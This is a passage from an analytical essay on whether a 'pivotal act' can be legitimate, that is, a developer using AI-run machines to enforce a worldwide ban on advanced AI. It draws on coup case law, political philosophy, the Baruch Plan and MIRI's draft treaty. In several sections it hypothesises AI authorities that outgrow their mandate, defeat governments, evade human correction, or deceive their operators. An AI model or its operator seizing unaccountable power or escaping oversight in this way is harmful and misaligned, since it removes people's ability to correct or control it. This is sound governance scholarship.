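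The developer would have to show that its rule was firmly established and had no rival. The machines might establish it very firmly, but Kenya would still have a parliament and a president that claimed the right to decide what Kenyans may build. On the Fijian view, they would count as rivals even if they never tried to fight the machines, as long as they were willing to take that power back. The developer could show it had no rival only if Kenya's government gave up its claim, for instance by passing the ban as a statute, and the ban would then be law because parliament had enacted it.

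Widespread compliance with the ban would be weak evidence for the condition that people by and large obey. Hardly anyone in Kenya would be training a forbidden AI, because hardly anyone was doing so before the ban. They would simply be carrying on as before, like Fiji's land registry clerks, who kept working whoever claimed to govern. The relevant people are the few who would build such systems if they could, and the machines stop them by melting their chips, whether or not they decide to obey.

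The developer's case would be weakest on acceptance. Haynes wanted proof that obedience came from support and not from fear, and people have good reason to fear machines that can hold off an army. Many Kenyans, perhaps most, might sincerely welcome the ban. But the developer would have to prove it with something like a referendum, which would be as weak a proof as Napoleon's plebiscites.

Haynes's last condition is that the regime must not appear "oppressive and undemocratic". A narrow ban that left hospitals, schools and newspapers alone might not be very oppressive, and a Kenyan would have far more freedom under it than a Fijian had under the emergency decrees. It would still plainly be undemocratic, since Kenyans did not elect the people who run it and could not remove them. Read literally, Haynes's words exclude only a regime that is both, so a mild ban might pass. But he also wrote that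 a regime should become legal only when the people accept and approve of it, and the ban fails that test.

The developer would do better to plead necessity, for which Haynes also set conditions. There must be an urgent need that the constitution did not foresee, with no other reasonable course open, and the action must do no more than the need requires. It must not impair citizens' constitutional rights, and its sole purpose must not be to strengthen the new regime. A single strike hours before someone switched on a lethal system might satisfy most of these conditions, though destroying people's property would be a problem. A standing prohibition fits much less well, because necessity lasts only as long as the emergency, and Haynes required a return to constitutional methods within a reasonable time after it ends. If the ban runs for thirty years, Kenya's parliament will have had time to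 pass its own law, and the developer can no longer claim there was no other course. A court could still uphold some of the ban's side effects. If the developer's staff had certified a type of chip as permitted and a Kenyan shop had sold a thousand of them, the sales could stand, as the marriages in the rebel states did.

### Obedience where nobody can disobey

Courts treat obedience to a new regime as evidence of acceptance because people can usually disobey. The strength of that evidence depends on how free they are to do so. Suppose a judge thinks people are equally likely to accept or reject the regime. She estimates a 95% chance of widespread obedience if they accept it and a 40% chance if they reject it, since fear or habit would make some of them obey anyway. If she then sees widespread obedience, the probability of acceptance rises from 50% to about 70%. The figures are made up, but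 the Fijian judges reasoned the same way when they asked whether people had been free to protest.

Now suppose that machines make disobedience impossible. The judge has a 100% chance of seeing complete conformity whether people accept the ban or hate it, so her odds that they accept it stay at 1 to 1. Cullinan thought that years of unwilling obedience would eventually amount to acquiescence, and the Fijian court agreed that acceptance becomes more likely as time passes. This makes sense for soldiers and clerks, who could have stopped cooperating at any time. But if a ban needs nobody's cooperation, conformity is not evidence of acceptance, however long it lasts.

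Kelsen's own test has a similar difficulty. He asked whether people apply and obey a set of rules, and he assumed that they could break them. A locked door keeps people out, but it is not a law. If the developer's machines only destroyed hardware, a lawyer could reasonably argue that they had changed what people can do but not the law. A new legal order would begin to appear if officials applied the developer's rules themselves, for example by refusing import licences for banned chips or dismissing lawsuits like the one in Nairobi.

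### No court above the whole world

The Kenyan court would probably decide for the company easily. Its judges would owe nothing to the developer and would still hold office under Kenya's constitution, just as the Fijian judges held theirs under constitutions older than the coup. Their ruling would settle the law only in Kenya. A German court might take a different view of necessity, but the machines would keep working in both countries.

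Hahlo distinguishes between judges assessing a rebel government from inside the territory it controls, from the country it broke away from, and from a neutral country. This matters because the rebels have no power over judges in the second and third groups. After a pivotal act, every court in the world would sit in territory where the ban applied, so none could consider the ban as an outsider.

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, so a company cannot be a party. Kenya might be able to sue the developer's home state for having allowed or ordered the attack. If that state disobeyed the judgment, Kenya would have to ask the Security Council to enforce it, and any permanent member could veto enforcement.

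Any of these courts would also need someone to carry out its orders. Madzimbamuto stayed in prison after his wife won in London, because the prison governor worked for Smith. The Fijian judges ruled against a government that cooperated with them and even provided their security during the hearing.

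## Acting first and letting humanity decide later: promises to hand power back

No court or parliament could authorise a pivotal act for the whole world, and few of its defenders claim otherwise. Its defenders instead promise that the actor will only end the danger from AI, and that humanity will then decide its own future. There are at least three versions of this promise, which differ in who would make that decision.

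### Leaving no fingerprints

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, often heard the objection that a small group should not have so much control over everyone's fate. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) largely agreed. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration but saw none, so he thought the job would fall to whoever happened to be at "ground zero". He called it morally imperative that this group not directly decide how the future goes.

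In Soares's plan, the actor first makes the world stable, so that nobody can destroy it with AI, and then passes the larger questions to "some healthy process" that leaves room for moral growth. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had made their morals permanent 2,000 years ago. He thinks any modern society that did the same would cause a comparable tragedy.

Soares does not specify the process or who would run it, though he doubts that an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would work. He is optimistic because people could take their time once the danger was over, and because the alignment researchers he knows take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. He also expects that a team able to end the danger would be unusually sane, and so unusually willing to give up control. This last reason is weak, because Napoleon was extraordinarily competent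 and still made himself emperor, and because the person in charge of the AI might be a chief executive or a defence minister rather than one of Soares's colleagues.

A commenter objected that no neutral process exists, because whoever picks one relies on their own values. Another replied that Soares only wanted to stop the operator's present values from counting for more than other people's. That aim is reasonable, but the operator would still decide whether to consult individuals, governments or a panel of philosophers, and these might give very different answers.

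### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky had worked out a candidate for the process long before, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

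A very advanced AI would make the same kind of correction for everybody, on much harder questions. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%. The result need not be permanent, because the extrapolated wishes might favor a legislature or a constitution instead.

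The AI would do the extrapolating, but its programmers would choose its starting rules. Yudkowsky thought programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* treats extrapolated volition as far too difficult for the first advanced AI. That AI would instead perform a pivotal act, and people could agree in advance to try extrapolated volition afterwards. A developer could therefore promise it as the next step, but could not use it beforehand to find out whether people would want their GPUs burned.

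The starting rules could matter a great deal. One commenter on the page noted that people might argue for giving equal weight to everyone alive, to everyone who has ever lived, or to people in proportion to their present influence. Even an equal vote can go badly wrong, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023 after a criticism by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the AI settles disagreements by bargaining, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose also that 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1% nearly everything in return for being left alone. An actor who sincerely promised to consult everyone could therefore still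 hand the future to the cruellest people by choosing one bad rule.

Programmers would want to check the result before the AI acted on it, but anyone who can reject the result has power over it. Arbital describes letting one person see the outcome and approve or reject it once. It also describes a check in which the AI separately extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them approve or reject what everybody else would want. If they reject both the main result and a modified version, the AI shuts down. This is meant to stop a cruel majority from, for instance, legalising the enslavement of artificial minds. It would be a good safeguard against that, but would also give the founders a permanent veto over humanity's first decision.

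### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that people do the thinking themselves. Ord's strategy, as quoted in *What is existential security*, has three phases. Humanity first reaches a state where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then spends a long time working out what is worth doing (the long reflection), and only afterwards tries to achieve it. In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord says that humanity would "have room to breathe". EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the long reflection might last, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

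While everybody took part in the reflection, someone would have to keep the risk low. According to the EA Forum page, critics including the economist Robin Hanson object that reducing the risk that far would almost certainly require the large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to postpone, about such things as global governance and space colonisation. A pivotal act would settle one of the biggest questions, who controls the most powerful technology, before people began reflecting.

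*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, sometimes neglect the lessons of economics, political science and law, and it uses the long reflection as an example. The complaint seems fair here. Ord and MacAskill have thought hard about what people would discuss, but a discussion lasting centuries also needs rules about who may speak, who may end it and who enforces those rules.

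### Asking people afterwards

The most straightforward way for an actor to gain legitimacy is to ask the people it rules for their consent and accept their answer. If they are free to refuse but consent, they give it a legitimacy that no amount of good results can provide. People sometimes do this even for founders who broke the rules, as when the US Constitution was ratified in 1787 and 1788.

David Hume made the classic objection in 1748, against philosophers who argued that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared them to a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and stays only because he would drown if he left. After a pivotal act, people would likewise find themselves under the ban without having chosen it, and the actor would tell them that abandoning it meant death.

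A defender can reply that a dangerous alternative does not always make consent worthless. A patient who wakes after emergency surgery can validly consent to a second operation, even though she will die without it, if the surgeon has told her the truth and would accept a refusal. Her consent covers only the second operation. Similarly, a free vote could legitimise the ban from that day on, but it could not retroactively authorise the original strike.

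Humanity as a whole has never agreed to majority rule, so a country that voted 90% against the ban could still ask why votes cast elsewhere should bind it.

### A referendum in the fifth year

Suppose the actor melted the GPUs five years ago and now asks every adult in the world whether the ban should continue. People register on their phones, read about the issue on networks that the actor's AI protects, and vote with software the actor wrote. The actor announces that 80% voted yes.

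Two votes in Chile help in judging such a result. In 1980 General Augusto Pinochet's military government put a new constitution to the public with no electoral register and with political parties banned. It reported that about two-thirds had voted yes. In October 1988 it asked voters whether Pinochet should have eight more years as president, and he lost by about 56% to 44%. He controlled the country both times, but by 1988 the authorities had registered the voters, the opposition had fifteen minutes of television a night for nearly a month, and its agents were collecting results from polling stations for their own count.

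A "no" in the fifth year would need similar support:

- **Independent information.** Scientists outside the actor's control would need years of access to the evidence about the banned systems, and a way to publish that the actor could not filter.
- **Rival organisation.** Opponents would have to be free to raise money, campaign and propose an alternative, such as a ban run by somebody else.
- **An outside count.** Voters could use paper ballots, which local officials would keep. A random sample of 2,500 ballots shows the "yes" share to within about two percentage points, nineteen times out of twenty, so observers could check the total without any AI. The sample is useless if the actor can swap the ballots first.
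- **A real capacity to undo the ban.** Other people would have to be able to switch off the machines without the actor's help. For example, fifteen institutions in different countries could each hold part of a code, with any nine parts enough to stop the machines. They would need to test it in one region before the vote, because otherwise voters would have only the actor's word that it worked.

In Chile the last of these came from inside the regime. On the night of the 1988 vote, the head of the air force publicly acknowledged Pinochet's defeat before the government did, and the other commanders reportedly refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. An actor with obedient machines has no commanders who might refuse, so somebody would have to deliberately build in the capacity to refuse well before anyone needed it.

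If all four were in place, an 80% "yes" would be impressive. If only the fourth were missing, the actor would still learn what people thought, as with an opinion poll, but could ignore the result.

### Whether a ban that voters can lift is worth having

A defender might object that all this defeats the purpose, since voters who can switch off the machines can also bring back the danger.

Suppose again that safe AI takes thirty years to develop, and that people vote on the ban every five years until then, for a total of five votes. If each vote has a 10% chance of lifting the ban too early, the chance that the ban stays in place through all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Even with a 2% chance at each vote, there is about a 10% chance that the ban ends early. The figures are invented, but someone who expects ending the ban early to cause extinction would find either result alarming.

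The difficulty is central to Soares's plan. He wants the danger to be over before anyone makes lasting decisions. But until somebody knows how to build AI safely, the danger is over only if nobody can restart it, not even a majority of voters. Humanity would therefore be free to settle every question except the one the actor had acted on.

Part of the answer is to put two questions on the ballot, one about the ban and one about who runs it. Voters could then transfer the machines from the actor to an agency they trusted more, without interrupting the ban. This alone would remove much of the objection to the actor's rule, though its successor might be less competent.

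Voters could also agree that a "no" takes effect only if a second vote confirms it two years later. If each vote independently had a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of the ban ending early in each round would drop to 1%, and the ban would survive all five rounds about 95% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because people who are wrong in one year are often still wrong two years later.

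Democracies already have some rules that no majority can change. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish its guarantee of human dignity, and few Germans think this makes their constitution illegitimate. So a ban would not be illegitimate merely because voters could never lift it. But elected state parliaments approved the Basic Law, and Germans can vote out the governments that operate under it. An actor that refuses to let voters lift the ban could still let them choose who enforces it. If it does not, most people would not say it had left the future to humanity.

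### Relying on consent that people would have given

When there is no time for a vote, the actor can argue that people would have consented. Paramedics treat unconscious strangers on this basis, and nearly everyone would want to be saved from being killed by someone else's AI.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out, when discussing a different theory, that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. Even if your neighbour would have sold you his bicycle for £100 last week, you may not take it today and leave the money.

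Yudkowsky's own paper contains a more awkward objection. He says people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too inclined to interfere with others for those others' own good. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligent AI, but a company's directors are people, so his rule applies to them. Many people are in Fred's position, having heard the argument that advanced AI will kill everyone and not believed it.

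The developer could answer that it cannot let Fred's mistake kill everybody else. That may be a good reason to stop Fred, but it rests on other people's safety and does not depend on what Fred would have wanted. Hypothetical consent is a stronger justification for acting on behalf of people who have never considered the question. Even then, it stops applying once they can answer for themselves, just as a paramedic can no longer rely on it once the patient wakes up and can answer.

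### Relying on good results

Saving the world would not give an actor authority, though the actor would be tempted to say it did. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's term for this mistake, the "expert/boss fallacy", which means inferring a right to give orders from superior knowledge.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a more careful theory, which Rost considers the most promising for an authority far more capable than its subjects. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. A skier already has a reason to avoid avalanches. If she avoids them better by obeying a ranger's closures than by judging the snow herself, the ranger has authority over her about avalanches, even if she cannot follow his reasoning. An engineer already has a reason not to build something that kills everyone. She may judge the risk badly,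 especially if her salary depends on building it, and a ban could help her act on that reason.

The theory depends on people being able to assess the authority's record, and Rost doubts they could. The skier can see avalanches come down on closed slopes, but under a successful ban, nobody would see what the forbidden systems would have done. An actor that understood the world much better than people do could also influence the measures they used to judge it.

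The actor could partly overcome this by making predictions that others could test. It might forecast which small, permitted systems would begin to deceive their operators, and invite independent laboratories to check. Ten years of accurate forecasts would give the engineer some reason to defer to it about larger systems, but not about anything else. On Raz's theory, the actor could therefore gain authority over dangerous AI and still have none over hospitals, newspapers or the next election.

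### Giving the power up

An actor that truly gives up its power doesn't have to justify continuing to rule, which makes abdication attractive to people who doubt the other routes. Rost cites Cincinnatus, whom the Roman Senate made dictator in 458 BC. He dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned.

Rost thinks the arrangement worked because the dictator was not far more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. He also cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who found that mechanisms for ending emergency power are weaker than those for granting it. A developer with machines that can hold off an army would have little to fear from breaking its promise to hand power back.

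Resigning does not excuse what came before, either. Sulla took Rome by force, had himself made dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, killed many opponents and rewrote the constitution. He later gave up the office voluntarily, but few historians judge the killings less harshly because of it.

An actor that abdicates also has to give the controls to somebody, and choosing a successor is a considerable use of power. Handing over the controls would not give the successor a right to them, just as a thief cannot make a stranger the owner of a car by handing him the keys. The best reply is that the actor could return the power to its previous holders, as a thief can return the car. This could work for each government's right to decide what people build on its territory. But no government ever had the right to switch off AI everywhere, so the worldwide controls have no previous owner. Governments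 would have to agree to create one. The actor could offer them the controls and destroy its own access, but it could not make the agreement for them.

### The kind master

An actor's good intentions may do little for other people's freedom until it steps down. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. In his view, one person dominates another by having an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if the power goes unused. The slave of a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind. On this account, an actor that sincerely plans to hand power back in five years still dominates everyone until then.

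A developer could fairly answer that people are already dominated. Several companies may each be able to risk everybody's life, and hardly anyone outside them can stop it. A pivotal act that ended this would replace several masters with one who was harder to resist, since governments can still regulate, tax or close an AI company, but they could not close an actor whose machines had defeated them. The trade might be worth making to stay alive. Pettit's theory is compatible with that judgment, but it still counts the result as domination and requires looking for a way to bring the master under control.

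### Checks that fail together

Rost asks whether such control is possible when the authority is much more capable than the people it governs. He imagines an AI with a limited task, such as monitoring existential risks, under a constitution that lets people override it and requires them to renew its mandate regularly. He assumes the AI honestly tries to do its job, then applies six tests.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
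|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons it gives? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
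| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where smaller bodies cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Do other institutions keep working if it breaks? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The failures would also come together. A central bank publishes its minutes, answers questions from legislators, and has a governor whom politicians can replace. Each of these can work when another does not. Suppose each misses a serious abuse one time in five, independently of the others. All three then miss it only one time in 125. But if all three depend on whether the overseers can understand what an AI is doing, and they fail to understand one time in five, all three miss the abuse one time in five. The overseers still have three checks on paper, but in practice they have one. (The numbers are only an illustration, as Rost's argument is not quantitative.)

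Rost considers the objection that an authority nobody can understand was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on these tests, and that central banks largely pass the accountability test. This shows that the tests can be met, though it will not persuade someone who rejects democratic theory altogether. A more important qualification is that his finding that the AI fails on legitimacy assumes people could not follow its reasoning even with full access to it. He accepts that if better tools made the reasoning understandable, this failure would become an engineering problem.

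His imagined AI has a constitution, a mandate and a renewal date, but an actor that had just performed a pivotal act would have none of these at first. If the actor's own staff, like everyone else, could not follow their AI's reasoning, they might be unable to keep a promise they had made in good faith.

Rost also describes how a limited authority grows. It exceeds its mandate in a crisis, and the ability that makes its intervention effective also makes people likely to approve it afterwards. Most people would probably vote yes in the fifth year if they believed the actor had saved their lives, so it is more important that other people hold the evidence, the ballots and the switch before the actor intervenes, while they can still understand what they are being given.

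## Agreements to stop a dangerous technology: from the Baruch Plan to the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026

If governments agreed to stop dangerous AI, no developer would have to do it for them and ask for approval afterwards. Governments tried to reach a similar agreement on atomic weapons in 1946, when only the United States had them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) treats that attempt as a precedent for controlling AI. The attempt failed, and some people who had hoped for an agreement began to argue for using force.

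### The Baruch Plan

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium, and license the harmless ones. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought an agency had to know more than anyone else to recognise a secret weapons project.

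Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized an Authority plant on its territory. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch asked them to give up the veto on this one subject, so that none of them could use it to protect itself after violating the agreement.

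The United States would give up its bombs last, once the controls were working. Until then the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and place its uranium under the Authority while the Americans kept their arsenal. The Soviet government proposed that disarmament come before controls. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months of ratification, and the veto would remain. Each side wanted the other to go first. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

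The Soviet Union also objected to who would run the Authority. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky complained that it would be an American-dominated trust, acting by majority vote outside the Security Council. The commission's vote on 30 December 1946 suggests that he had a point. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* records that ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In an Authority with a similar membership, the Soviet government could expect to lose every important vote.

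The Americans negotiated stiffly. Time's *The Inflexibles* describes Baruch insisting that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, agree within three days, which annoyed Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. A softer offer might also have failed. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, and both countries continued their weapons programmes.

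The Spectator (1946) observed that the plan required "an authority to which every State must surrender sovereign rights". Baruch was therefore proposing to found a new power above the nations, at least on atomic energy. But it was only a proposal, and when the Soviet Union declined, it kept its uranium, its scientists and its veto.

### Russell and the threat of war

The United States could also have tried to impose its terms. Within days of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell considered this in *The Atomic Bomb* (1945). He preferred an international authority with the sole right to make the bombs, but expected neither Washington nor Moscow to consent. He described a "less Utopian and less desirable" possibility, in which the Americans would use their "temporary superiority" to disarm every country that would not join them in a close military alliance. He thought that if this took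 one or two wars, they would be short.

Russell's scenario has most of the features of a pivotal act. One actor has a short lead in a technology that might end civilisation, and uses the lead to stop its rivals from catching up. In 1945 he described this only as something a more imperialist America might do, but he soon recommended a version of it. That October he wrote that if the Soviet Union, after time to reflect, still refused to join a confederation, a war to compel it would be justifiable. In a speech of December 1947, reported by N.Z.P.A., he wanted an alliance willing to coerce "the recalcitrant minority", if necessary by war. Burnham (1947) similarly argued in *The Struggle for the World* that the only real alternatives were communist conquest of the world and a democratic order led by the United States and backed by the bomb.

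Russell's readers still disagree about what he was advocating. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz argues that Russell wanted to threaten war so that Russia would accept international control and no war would happen, and that he never called for an immediate, unconditional attack. Blitz contrasts him with Einstein, who also wanted a world government but would have set one up without the Russians if they refused, and let them join later.

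Threatening war is a way to avoid it only if the other side is likely to give in. In a letter that May, Russell (1948) wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He expected a Russian invasion to ruin Western Europe, and thought war would be worthwhile even so. By then his conditional threat was close to a proposal for war, so Blitz's distinction fits the articles of 1945 better than this letter.

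The case for the threat depended heavily on how likely an unchecked arms race was to end in catastrophe. Suppose that a war in 1946 would have killed 20 million people and removed the danger, and that an arms race had a 10% chance of killing a billion. The arms race would then kill 100 million people on average, and the threat would look justified even if Russia were certain to refuse. If the chance were 1%, the average would be 10 million, and the threat would be worth making only if Russia was more likely to yield than to fight. Nobody in 1946 could tell which probability was closer to the truth.

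Russell had written that either war or civilisation must end. Eighty years later both continue, and no country has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki. This may have been luck. It is also weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because governments that want to survive can deter one another, while a misaligned AI might not respond to deterrence at all. But Russell was brilliant and reasoned carefully about a real danger, and he was prepared to accept the ruin of Western Europe to avoid a future that has not arrived so far. His example should make anyone who plans to act alone on a similar forecast less confident in it.

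### Why the monopoly went unused

Russell's first explanation was that "respect for international justice" would hold Washington back. There were also military reasons. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946. Military strategists told Russell that neither these nor air power could stop the Red Army from reaching the Straits of Dover, and that the West should wait until Europe had recovered. Some people also doubted that the bomb had changed warfare much. *Russell and nuclear weapons studies* traces this view partly to the 1946 tests at Bikini, where most of the target ships stayed afloat.

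An American president would also have needed Congress to pay for the war, allies to provide airfields, and newly returned soldiers to go back overseas. American editors were reluctant too, and five American magazines turned down Russell's 1946 article on preventing war before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it, according to an editorial note published with the article (Russell 1946).

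These constraints offer little reassurance about AI. The Americans needed the cooperation of many people who might refuse, and their rival could retaliate severely against their allies. The developer in Yudkowsky's example would face neither difficulty. Its only remaining restraint would be its own respect for justice, the one restraint on Russell's list that does not depend on weakness.

### MIRI's change of strategy

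MIRI used to expect governments to fail at this. Its 2017 plan to end the acute risk period with a limited AI needed a breakthrough in alignment but no treaty. That year it began an ambitious research programme to help provide the breakthrough, but by the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that it had largely failed.

In 2023 MIRI made an international halt its main objective, because it had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time and because, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. It still thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of worse. According to MIRI (2025), the results include a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, about seven full-time communications staff, and a separate team that works out how a halt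 could operate.

MIRI changed its mind more about who should act than about what has to happen. Under its proposal, governments would maintain a ban on work on superintelligence until researchers could make it safe, which might take decades. The proposal is by far the most detailed example of what Critch called a pivotal process. Yudkowsky had pressed Critch to say who would hold the weapons and what would happen to countries that refused, and MIRI has now had to answer both questions itself.

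MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out a route to the treaty in stages. The United States and China would start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would track the chips on its own territory. Next they would tell each other about their most capable systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and only after that sign an agreement and invite other countries to join. Either government could stop at any stage with little loss. A developer about to melt the world's GPUs has no such stopping points, because outsiders would see nothing before the final step.

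### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, published a full draft agreement in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles, many modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The limits apply to the computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP). Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could use more than 10^24. By 2025, about thirty models had already used over ten times the upper limit, so the limits would ban training at a scale developers had already reached.

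Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored buildings. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. At realistic settings, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of permitted size would be too slow to do much harm. The ban also covers research into more efficient training methods, since these would make any limit on chips less useful.

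An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern all this by unanimous agreement. A technical body would run inspections and could adjust the limits, subject to the Council's veto. Other countries that joined could suggest amendments, which the Council would have to consider but need not adopt. Scher and colleagues say that this arrangement reflects who has the power to make an AI agreement work, and that the Council could admit more members later.

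Baruch had asked the great powers to give up their veto over punishment, whereas the MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto over nearly everything. The draft's arrangement is less fair but probably more realistic, because the Soviet Union had refused to join an authority in which others could outvote it. But if Washington or Beijing broke the agreement, the Council could not formally condemn it without its consent. The other government would have to rely on its own spies, sanctions and weapons, as it would without a treaty.

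### States that refuse

If only the cautious countries stopped, others would soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to be enforced even against states that never sign it, for the same reason that a developer who burned the GPUs once would have to burn them again.

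MIRI would first attract members by letting them use the coalition's supervised computers and helping poorer countries with the costs. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and coalition members might refuse to import their AI services. Outsiders would struggle to replace the chips, since a handful of companies in a few countries make the most advanced ones. A researcher who moved to a country outside the coalition to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

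Sanctions would come next, then force as a last resort. Article XII of the draft allows a member to take "Protective Actions" against any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. These actions could include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had gone. It could not annex territory or change the target state's government. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards.

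The ban would also apply to states that left the agreement. A withdrawing state would have to give a year's notice and help dismantle its capacity to build superintelligence, and the other members could still attack it if it later resumed the work. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, can leave after three months' notice and is then no longer bound by it.

### Treaty power or a founding by a coalition

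Most of these measures are ordinary. Two governments may agree to stop their own companies from training large models. They may also refuse to sell chips to a third country, which has no right to buy them. During the Cold War, a group of Western countries coordinated this kind of embargo on sales of computer chips and other goods to the communist states. An embargo can do serious harm, but the country under it remains free to make what it can.

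A treaty cannot authorize bombing a country that did not sign it, because under a basic rule of international law, treaties impose no obligations on outsiders without their consent. In the draft, members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a non-member under attack has made no such promise.

Scher and colleagues rely instead on every state's right of self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", though many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen. Building a dangerous AI is not an armed attack in the usual sense, and the draft would allow a strike against a country that was only about to start building one. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, arguing that it would one day produce weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

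The draft's precedents include the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges in about 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states sometimes attack a weapons programme, but they don't establish a right to do so. The sanctions on Iran and Iraq had better authority because the Security Council imposed them, and the draft mentions the Council as one body to appeal to before using force. A Council decision would settle the legal question, since UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, but the coalition would hold only two of the five vetoes, so another permanent member could block it.

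A single strike on a laboratory days from switching on a lethal system could be self-defence if the evidence was good. Article XII goes further, because it is part of a general rule, with no end date, that two governments write, revise and enforce against everybody. Even a country that never joined would be subordinate to them on AI. The coalition would therefore be founding a new authority, with a mandate only from the states that had signed.

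Coalitions of states have founded institutions that outsiders came to accept. The UN Charter requires the organisation to make non-members follow its principles where this is necessary for peace. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had been able to create an organisation that even non-members had to recognise as a legal person. That ruling concerned the organisation's existence and did not give it unlimited power to impose prohibitions on outsiders. The court's reasoning also depended on the founders being so large a majority. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so a treaty between them would be a much weaker case than one that 150 countries had ratified.

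Even the two-country version would be better than a lone developer's ban, because people could read its rules before anyone enforced them. Governments that disliked it could argue, form their own bloc or bargain for seats on the Council, and at least one of the two founding governments has to face voters. The agreement still "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", according to the proposal itself, though less risk than the present course. The most useful safeguard would be to let states outside the Council judge whether an attack was justified, because under the draft a Council member that attacks can block a finding against itself.

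### The slowdown of autumn 2026

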